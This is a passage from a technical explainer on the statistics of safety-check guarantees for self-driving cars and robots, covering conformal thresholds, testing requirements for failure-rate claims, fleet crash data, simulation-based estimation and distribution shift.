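The same fixed threshold led to twice as many misses with one network as with the other, and calibration removed the difference. But the 5% limit applies to all fire and smoke images together. The two networks missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the smoke-only images, and fewer than 1% of those with both fire and smoke. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the misses were concentrated where an early warning would be most useful.

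Engineers can fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for each category. Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that the limit then holds within each category. However, to enforce a 5% limit separately for glare, fog, rain and darkness, engineers would need at least 19 dangerous cases of each. The check would also have to detect the condition to apply the right threshold.

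No useful threshold can catch every miss. In several of the missed images, the network found nothing and the score was zero. Catching these would require a threshold of zero, which would set off the alarm for every image. This helps explain why false alarms rise so steeply as the target falls from 5% to 1%.

### What 30 dangerous cases guarantee

Suppose engineers have 30 dangerous cases and set the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The ranking argument limits the probability of a miss to 1/31, or about 3.2%. This probability averages over both which new case arrives and which 30 cases the engineers collected. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) therefore describes the bound as a guarantee for a predictor that nobody has calibrated yet.

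Once the engineers have set the threshold, the check has one true miss rate, which may be higher or lower than 3.2%. Assume that the scores are continuous and the 30 cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Now consider the 5% of all dangerous cases that have the lowest scores. If at least one of the 30 recorded cases belongs to this group, the threshold is low enough to keep the true miss rate at or below 5%. If none does, the true miss rate exceeds 5%. Each recorded case falls outside the group with probability 0.95, so:

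P(true miss rate > 5%) = 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

About one calibration in five therefore produces a check that misses more than 5% of dangerous cases, although the average miss rate is 3.2%. About 4% of calibrations produce a check that misses more than 10%, by the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.95. The engineers cannot tell from the 30 scores whether their check has such a high miss rate, because every threshold set this way catches all 30.

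Vovk gives the general formula for any rank k. The true miss rate exceeds a level p exactly when fewer than k of the N recorded cases belong to the lowest-scoring fraction p, and the binomial distribution gives this probability. With 300 cases and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 15th-lowest score. The true miss rate still exceeds 5% in a little under half of calibrations, but now usually by only about a percentage point. A larger sample brings the miss rate closer to the target but doesn't make it likely to be below it.

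In the Lyft results of Luo and colleagues, the measured miss rate at a setting of 4% had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points over the 100 splits, which is more than the setting itself. The paper reports this as a variance of 0.0019 and describes it as very low. Some of the spread comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test set, so the true miss rates probably varied less.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

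Engineers who want a miss-rate limit that probably holds for their own check can choose a stricter threshold, using a rule from Tong, Feng and Li (2016), *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The rule chooses the highest threshold for which the probability of exceeding the target miss rate is at most δ. If δ is 5%, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the check's true miss rate is within the target.

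The more obvious approach is to choose a threshold that meets the target on the available data. In 1,000 simulated datasets with a target of 5%, only about half of the thresholds chosen this way had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, did no better.

The lowest recorded score is the strictest threshold the ranking can supply. If the missed-failure rate at that threshold still exceeds the target too often, no other rank will meet the requirement. Each target therefore requires a minimum number of cases, N, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes. For 95% confidence, (1 − target)ᴺ must be at most 0.05.

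| Target miss rate | Cases for the average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 30 cases, the lowest miss rate that engineers can guarantee with 95% confidence is 9.5%.

High confidence thus requires about three times as many cases. Luo and colleagues make the difference look larger by arguing that the standard approach needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², or about 600 by their formula for a 5% target and 95% confidence. That formula applies to estimating the miss rate at any threshold to within a fixed margin. The ranking rule avoids that harder task by using a threshold that catches every recorded case. This threshold is lower than the average guarantee requires, so it probably causes more false alarms.

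Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a similar guarantee for a single calibrated predictor. They argue that the average is a poor guide to one predictor when the calibration set is small, and that calibrating by region can leave few cases in each region even when the full dataset is large. Separate thresholds for glare and fog would raise the same problem.

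### One driver and a fleet

Most drivers will face few situations in which whether they crash depends on the alarm. A driver who knows nothing about how the calibration turned out can reasonably use the average, which gives a probability of at most 3.2% that the check will miss such a situation.

A fleet operator installs the same threshold in every car, so a bad calibration affects all of them, and more driving doesn't cancel out the error. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 dangerous situations a year. At the average miss rate, the check misses about 320 of them. But there is a 21% chance that the operator's threshold leads to an expected 500 or more misses a year, and a 4% chance that it leads to 1,000 or more. The operator therefore needs either a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence or a separate test of the finished check.

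Luo and colleagues give another reason the average is less reassuring for a fleet. The ranking argument requires each new case to be individually exchangeable with the calibration cases, but the new cases can depend on one another. If 200 cars drive into the same low sun on one morning, the check may fail in many of them at once. The average can be correct even if the misses arrive in clusters. A high-confidence limit on the miss rate does not prevent clusters either, because it limits how many misses occur in the long run, not when they occur.

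### Misses or false alarms

The ranking argument limits the error that can occur on the kind of case engineers use for calibration. Calibrating on dangerous cases limits misses. Many robot developers have no recorded failures, so they calibrate on successful runs and set the threshold near the top of those scores, which limits false alarms but does not limit misses.

Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs, and its engineers set the threshold at the 95th-lowest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This guarantee holds regardless of how failed runs score. The check misses no failures if they all score above the threshold, but it misses 95% of them if their scores have the same distribution as those of successful runs.

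*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, calibrates its detector only on normal runs and guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. The accuracy in the title is an experimental result that this guarantee does not cover. UNISafe's conformal threshold provides the same kind of guarantee.

Engineers without recorded failures can simulate them, provoke them in controlled tests or ask people to flag them, as in the drone experiments. The limit on misses then applies to failures like those. If real failures look different, exchangeability no longer holds.

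### How to read a published guarantee

Readers cannot tell which error a guarantee limits from the word "conformal" or from a phrase such as "error rate at most 5%". The standard statistical names can also mislead. Tong and colleagues call the error they limit "type I". Many engineers associate that term with false alarms, but in their example of cancer diagnosis it means a missed cancer.

The most reliable clue is the calibration data. The table applies this clue to several of the guarantees above and to two more for robots, from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025).

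| Source | Calibration cases | Error limited |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Unsafe situations | Misses |
| Feldman, Vincent and colleagues | States where a person stopped the flight | Misses |
| Sandireddy | Images with fire or smoke | Misses |
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Successful runs | False alarms |
| *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* | Successful runs | False alarms |

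If a paper states the guarantee as a formula, the event and the condition show the same thing. The guarantee in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* amounts to:

P(score exceeds the threshold at some step | the run succeeds) ≤ δ

δ bounds the probability of an alarm given a successful run, so it limits false alarms. A limit on missed failures would have the form P(no alarm | the run fails) ≤ ε. For example, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* calibrates using the action that led to a spill in each unsafe run, so that the fallback takes over before such an action.

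The formula should also make clear what counts as one case. A limit of 5% per run is much stricter than 5% per camera frame, since a run contains many frames. It also matters whether an alarm that arrives after a deadline counts as a miss, and how many calibration cases there are. Those cases should be separate events, since 30 frames from one drive into the sun are closer to one case than to 30. If the paper states no confidence level, the guarantee is probably an average.

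The exact rank of the score used as the threshold can also matter when there are few cases. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls its false-alarm level approximate because it takes the quantile of the calibration scores without the correction from N to N + 1. With 20 normal runs and a 5% target, the uncorrected rule sets the threshold at the 19th-lowest score, and the average false-alarm rate can reach 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the highest score, which keeps the average rate to at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

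## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Calibration sets a check's threshold while the check is still being built. Once the check is finished, the failure rate that a test can establish depends on how many independent cases the test contains and how many the check gets wrong. A modest test can support a claim that the check fails in at most a few per cent of cases, but no feasible test can directly support the much lower rates that life-critical systems require.

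### A test without failures

Suppose a check fails on each case with the same unknown probability p, and the cases are independent. The probability that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, this probability is 4.8% for 59 cases. So if a check handles 59 cases without a failure, either its failure rate is below 5% or it has had the kind of luck that occurs less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the test shows a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For any claimed rate p:

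(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 59 cases |
| 1% of cases | 299 cases |
| 1 in 1,000 cases | about 3,000 cases |
| 1 in a million cases | about 3 million cases |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

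The first three rows match the numbers for high-confidence thresholds because the argument is the same.

Only truly unsafe cases count towards a miss rate, so uneventful driving does not help. If the main function makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, collecting 59 errors takes about 59,000 hours of driving, and somebody has to recognise each error. As in calibration, frames from the same drive do not count as separate cases.

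A good check can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the claimed rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3/p cases without a failure. At a tenth of the claimed rate, the chance is 74%. Engineers can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure in about 4.7/p cases or two in about 6.3/p.

### When the check has failed a few times

The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with k failures in n cases. For a 95% interval, if the true rate equals the upper end, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and if it equals the lower end, the probability of seeing k or more is 2.5%.

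FAME, the rule-based pedestrian monitor that Yang and Wang tested, missed 2 of 31 failures, or 6.5%. The upper end of the interval is the p that solves:

(1 − p)³¹ + 31p(1 − p)³⁰ + 465p²(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two misses. The solution, about 21%, is the upper end of the interval, and the corresponding equation for the lower end gives 0.8%. The test is therefore compatible with a monitor that misses anywhere from one failure in 125 to one in five. If the monitor had missed 20 of 310 failures, the same proportion, the interval would run from about 4% to 10%.

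FAME gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. The 95% confidence interval for the per-drive false-alarm rate p runs from zero to the 3.6% that Yang and Wang report, which solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025. The result is compatible with an average of one false alarm every 28 drives, which few drivers would tolerate if the car braked each time.

These intervals account only for chance in a small sample. The mix of failures on real roads would differ from that in the drives Yang and Wang designed, so the true miss rate on real roads could lie outside the interval.

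### Rates too low to test

Civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

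Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system's average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the expected wait for a failure is 114 years. With ten copies, which they regard as a realistic maximum for expensive fault-tolerant systems, the wait is 114,000 years.

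They also examined whether engineers could save time by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement, which is called reliability growth modelling. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before it.

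Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. An observer can give it even odds of surviving another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate with it.

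Testing a main function and its check separately saves time only if engineers can produce the main function's failures artificially, and if the check handles artificial failures as it would natural ones. Suppose the target is one silent failure per billion hours. The system could meet it with a main function that fails once in 100,000 hours and a check that misses one in 10,000 of those failures. Testing the first claim takes 300,000 hours, and testing the second takes 30,000 failures of the main function. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting 30,000 natural failures takes 3 billion hours, the same as testing the whole system.

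### The mileage calculation for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Its benchmarks were the 2013 rates for human drivers in the US: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
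| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the zero-failure bound, 3 / 0.0000000109. The second row is larger because an estimate's precision depends on how many failures are observed. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 failures, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to drive that far.

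When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They concluded that developers could not test-drive enough to demonstrate safety before putting the cars on sale. Their calculation supports this for deaths, and for injuries unless the cars are much safer than human drivers. They also warned that simulation and other methods might still leave considerable uncertainty about safety.

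### What driverless fleets had shown by late 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table shows how many crashes with any reported injury it had per million miles, alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Miles driven | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
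| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 55 fewer than expected. This implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, well below 58, so the difference is far too large to be luck. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and it would show only that the death rate is no worse than the 2013 national average.

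Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the crash reports and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75% below). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

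The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of the human rate. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. In the 2026 study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. The uncertainty interval for two crashes extends from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

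### Why a crash rate does not reveal a check's miss rate

The fleet figures are strong evidence about Waymo's whole service where it operates. That service includes the driving software, its checks, the vehicle, route choice and remote staff who can advise the car. A low crash rate could mean that the checks catch nearly every error, or that the driving software makes so few errors that poor checks rarely matter.

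Other people's driving also affects the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. Even if a missed alarm had contributed to all ten, we could not calculate a miss rate, because we don't know how many situations called for an alarm. The same is true of the nine Tesla crashes.

The evidence is also limited to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and the cities in it have no appreciable snow. Only 2 of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and the researchers had no count of miles driven in the rain. Teoh and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to new locations or to other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

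### Starting from evidence gathered before the test

Mileage calculations count how far a car has driven and leave out everything else known about it. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. The participant proposes asking how much the driving adds to the claims engineers could already justify.

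Conservative Bayesian inference answers this without a complete description of prior beliefs. Engineers state one belief, for example that they are 90% sure the failure rate is at most ε, a value well below the rate p they want to claim. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. It puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. With θ for the prior confidence, the confidence after n cases without failure is at least:

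θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose ε is a tenth of p. If engineers start out 90% sure, they reach 95% after about 0.83/p cases instead of 3/p. For Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for deaths, this means 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If they start out only 50% sure, they need 3.3/p, or 300 million miles, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed.

The 90% is hard to justify. One possible basis is the record of earlier products from the same development process. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2) after n successes in a row, so eight successes would give 90%. But all eight products would need to have operated long enough to show that their failure rates were at most ε, and the new product would have to resemble them closely. Confidence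 based on analysis is also open to doubt. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the intensive analyses used to authorise systems are "so often wrong".

### Making rare failures common in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than a road does. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated case x a weight, its probability in real operation divided by its probability in the simulation:

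estimated failure rate = average of (1 if the check fails on x, otherwise 0) × P_real(x) / P_sim(x)

Suppose severe glare occurs in 0.1% of drives, and the check fails in 10% of those and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 drives, so seeing 100 failures takes about a million ordinary simulated drives. If half of the simulated drives have glare instead, about 100 failures occur in 2,000 drives, which is 500 times fewer drives. To correct for the extra glare, each failure gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, again 1 in 10,000.

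The estimate is correct only if simulated glare causes silent failures as often as real glare does and glare occurs in 0.1% of drives. If glare occurs in 0.3% of drives, the true rate is three times the estimate. The estimate also omits any kind of failure that the simulation never produces, and the confidence interval does not account for this omission.

Engineers rarely know in advance which situations to favour, so adaptive methods learn this from earlier simulations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when they were most likely to reveal a weakness. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by these simulated vehicles. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. Its weights depend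 on a model of how often people make such manoeuvres, and the experiment tested a complete driving system rather than a separate safety check.

An adaptive search designed only to find failures does not provide a failure rate, because ten failures it finds could come from a common weakness or an extremely rare one. The search helps engineers repair the check, but a claim about the check's miss rate also requires importance weights.

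### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Real trials can reveal how far a simulator is wrong. In prediction-powered inference, engineers run many simulated cases and repeat a small random sample of them in reality. The estimate is:

failure rate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

The second term removes the simulator's average error, so a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the pairs represent real operation.

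The saving depends on how often the real and simulated results disagree. Suppose the real failure rate is 10%, and the results disagree in 4% of cases: only the real check fails in 2%, and only the simulated check fails in another 2%. With many simulations, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the differences between the paired results, whose variance is 0.04. The variance of the real results alone is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the combined method needs only about 44% as many real trials. But if the real failure rate is 1% and the results disagree in 1.5% of cases, the differences vary more than the real results do, and adding the simulator makes the estimate worse.

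In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this approach to measure how well robot arms performed manipulation tasks. It needed a modest 20–25% fewer real trials to produce bounds of similar width. The method is less useful for very rare failures. If 59 pairs of real and simulated trials all agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 5%, so even a million simulations without a miss would not rule out a real miss rate that high.

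### Stopping when the answer is clear

A sequential test lets engineers look at the result after every case and stop as soon as it is decisive. It needs a special stopping rule, because if engineers simply restarted the 59-case test after each failure until the check passed, even a bad check would eventually pass.

Suppose engineers want to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 5%. After each test, they divide the probability of all the results so far if the miss rate is 1% by their probability if it is 5%. This ratio starts at 1. Each danger the check catches multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.042, and each miss multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. The engineers accept the check if the ratio reaches 20 and reject it if the ratio falls to 1/20. If the true miss rate is 5% or higher, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the engineers look at the results.

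A check that misses nothing passes after 73 cases, compared with 59 in the fixed test. A single miss adds about 40 cases but does not end the test, and a check that misses 20% of dangers typically fails after about a dozen cases. The test saves cases mostly by rejecting bad checks early. Engineers must choose the two limits beforehand, and the miss rate must stay the same throughout the test.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for deciding which of two robot controllers succeeds more often. The test required up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods, and the reduction was largest when the controllers were hardest to tell apart. Showing that a miss rate is extremely low is harder than comparing two controllers, and no stopping rule can support a claim of a 1 in 1,000 miss rate from a few dozen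 cases.

### What a software update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the tested system is the one in use. Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument depends on "invariance in a system and the way it is used". An update breaks this assumption even if it is meant to repair a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that long operation without a new failure seems to be the only way to gain high confidence that a repair hasn't made the system worse.

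After a small change to a check, earlier test results should still count as evidence, but less than new ones. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a check misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous cases, and then install an update that they think has a 5% chance of pushing the rate above that limit. They should now be only about 90% sure (0.95 × 0.95). To get back to 95%, they need at least 720 new dangerous cases without a miss, even if a check that meets the limit never misses.

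Engineers can easily replay old recordings through the new version to see whether it still catches the dangers that the old one caught. If they used the same recordings to design the update, success on them is weak evidence of how the new version will perform on new cases. Replay is also less informative after an update to the main function, because the updated function makes different errors and may steer the car into situations that the old one never encountered. Simulations by Terrosi and colleagues showed that an unchanged check can then have a much higher miss rate.

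Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, on the grounds that dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. It uses other methods to judge whether each new release is ready. In the first half of 2026 its fleet drove roughly 16 million miles a month. At its average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, while human drivers would have about 60, so Waymo could detect a return to the human rate after a month with one release. To accumulate 275 million miles on one release, Waymo would have to keep it unchanged for about a year and a half.

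## Keeping an error rate in bounds when inputs change

The miss-rate limits described so far assume that new dangerous cases resemble the ones engineers recorded or tested. Moving a car to a foggier city breaks this assumption. Several methods can still limit an error rate after such a change, but each needs either an assumption about the change or knowledge of how new cases turned out.

### Two worlds with identical images

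Suppose a car records 10,000 frames in a new city, 1,000 of them in fog. Its safety check raises an alarm when a frame scores above 0.5, and every foggy frame scores 0.2. The hypothetical worlds below have the same images, main function outputs and check scores. They differ only in that the fog in world B hides a pedestrian in 100 of the frames.

| | Errors in clear air | Errors in fog | Miss rate |
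|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 90, all caught | 0 | 0% |
| World B | 90, all caught | 100, all missed | 53% |

A method that uses only the images and scores must give the same answer in both worlds, so it cannot estimate the miss rate correctly in both. It could avoid misses in both by raising an alarm for every foggy frame. In world A that would cause 1,000 false alarms, about 10% of the safe frames. Recording more frames wouldn't help, because they would also look the same in both worlds.

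Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without a further assumption that fixes how the correct answers depend on them. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for conformal thresholds in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They construct pairs of scenarios with identical inputs in which any rule that meets its error limit in both must be needlessly cautious in one.

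Different kinds of shift can produce the same inputs, so assuming that the shift is of some familiar kind is not enough. Suppose half of the recorded frames were dark, and the main function was wrong on 20% of the dark frames and 5% of the bright ones. The check raises an alarm for every dark frame and no bright one. In operation, 60% of the frames are dark.

| | Main function wrong | Silent failures |
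|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 12.5% of frames | 2.5% of frames |
| Operation, under covariate shift | 14% | 2.0% |
| Operation, under label shift | 41.7% | 8.3% |

Under covariate shift, the error rates within dark frames and within bright frames stay the same. Under label shift, dark frames still make up 80% of the errors and 46% of the correct outputs, so their overall share can reach 60% only if errors become more than three times as common. One cannot tell from the images alone which calculation is right. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves.

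Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's error rate on new inputs without using outcomes for those inputs. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is their estimate of the new error rate. In tests on many kinds of shift, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts.

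Han and colleagues measured how thresholds perform after real changes in inputs. They calibrated a separate threshold for each class so that the classifier's list of plausible labels would include the correct one in 90% of cases. This is the same technique as calibrating only on dangerous cases.

| Change | All classes together | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions filmed from another angle | 93% | 88% |
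| Human actions by other people | 88% | 77% |
| Small photographs with image faults | 82% | 67% |
| Human actions from another dataset | 49% | 0.1% |

The worst of 60 or 100 classes would fall somewhat below 90% by chance alone, so the first row shows little real damage. In the last row, the list almost never included the correct label for at least one of the five classes. Han and colleagues note that one cannot predict from the old thresholds alone which outcome will occur.

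### Changes of limited size

The simplest useful assumption limits how much more common any kind of dangerous case can become. Suppose each kind makes up at most B times as large a share of dangerous cases in the new conditions as it did in calibration. The missed cases are among them, so their share can also grow by at most a factor of B:

new miss rate ≤ B × old miss rate

A miss rate of 1% therefore becomes at most B%. Suppose 1% of the dangerous cases in calibration involved glare, and the check missed 60% of those and 0.4% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 1%. In a sunnier city, 10% of dangerous cases involve glare, so B is 10. The miss rate rises to 6.4%, within the limit of 10%.

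Engineers can allow for the change in advance by calibrating for a target B times as strict. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% with B = 10, they need to calibrate for 0.5%. This takes 199 dangerous cases instead of 19 for the average guarantee, and 598 instead of 59 for 95% confidence. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

The bound does not hold for inputs that calibration never included, because their frequency rises from zero and no finite factor B covers that increase. If horses never appeared among the calibration cases and make up a tenth of the new dangerous cases, the check could miss that entire tenth. The engineers would also have to justify the value of B with evidence other than the calibration data.

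Other methods assume a limit on the distance between the old and new distributions. One measure of this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A miss is an event, so the miss rate can rise by at most this distance. If the distance is 14 percentage points, calibrating on the old data cannot guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% unless the check raises an alarm on every input.

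Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, estimated this distance for the error scores of two simulated cars. A bounded-shift method with a 10% error target can only allow for distances below 0.10. Even under the training conditions, the distances were 0.14 and 0.16, and with disturbed sensors or more traffic they reached up to 0.45. Small samples probably inflated these estimates, since one car had only about ten calibration runs. The bounded-shift method's predictions stayed within their error margin on at most 52% of steps, although the target was 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction did better, even though the bounded-shift method is meant to be more cautious, so the result may partly reflect this particular implementation.

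A related assumption concerns the system's behaviour instead of its inputs. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a range for the probability of each transition between states, such as 10% to 30% for a vehicle entering the runway. Their monitor estimates risk using the values in these ranges that make it highest. They prove that this estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations, if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. The guarantee no longer holds if a shift moves a probability outside its range.

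### Giving old cases new weights

If engineers know how the inputs have changed, they can correct for it instead of preparing for the worst. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = probability of x in the new conditions / probability of x in the old conditions

To limit misses, engineers use only the dangerous cases. They choose the highest threshold for which the combined weight of the new case and the recorded cases below the threshold is at most the target share of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary ranking rule.

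Suppose engineers have 100 dangerous cases, 90 by day and 10 at night, and the night cases have the ten lowest scores, but in operation half of the dangerous cases will occur at night. Each night case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each day case gets 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

| | Threshold for a 10% target | Recorded night cases missed | Expected share of new cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10th-lowest score | 9 of 10 | about 45% |
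| Corrected weights | 2nd-lowest score | 1 of 10 | about 5% |

The last column assumes that new night cases score like the recorded ones. The correction depends on only ten night cases, so it is less reliable than the total of 100 suggests. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of reliability and a common measure of it, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

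Here it is 36, so the 100 weighted cases are worth roughly as much as 36 unweighted ones.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The guarantee also requires that every input possible in the new conditions was possible in the old ones, as *JAWS* (2022) explains. If the recordings contained no night cases, there would be none to give more weight to. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) bases the guarantee on a known ratio of probabilities, but engineers usually have to estimate that ratio, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the estimated weights are wrong, the real miss rate can exceed the limit without any sign of trouble.

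Label shift changes the frequency of unsafe cases but not the miss rate, so it allows a different correction. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to estimate the new frequencies without labels. For a safety check, the calculation uses this relation:

alarm rate = share unsafe × (1 − miss rate) + share safe × false-alarm rate

Suppose the check misses 20% of unsafe cases, has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and now raises an alarm in 5.9% of all cases. If label shift is the right assumption, 5% of cases are unsafe, and the check silently misses 1% of all cases. But the alarm rate would be the same if no case were unsafe and fog had raised the false-alarm rate to 5.9%.

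### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

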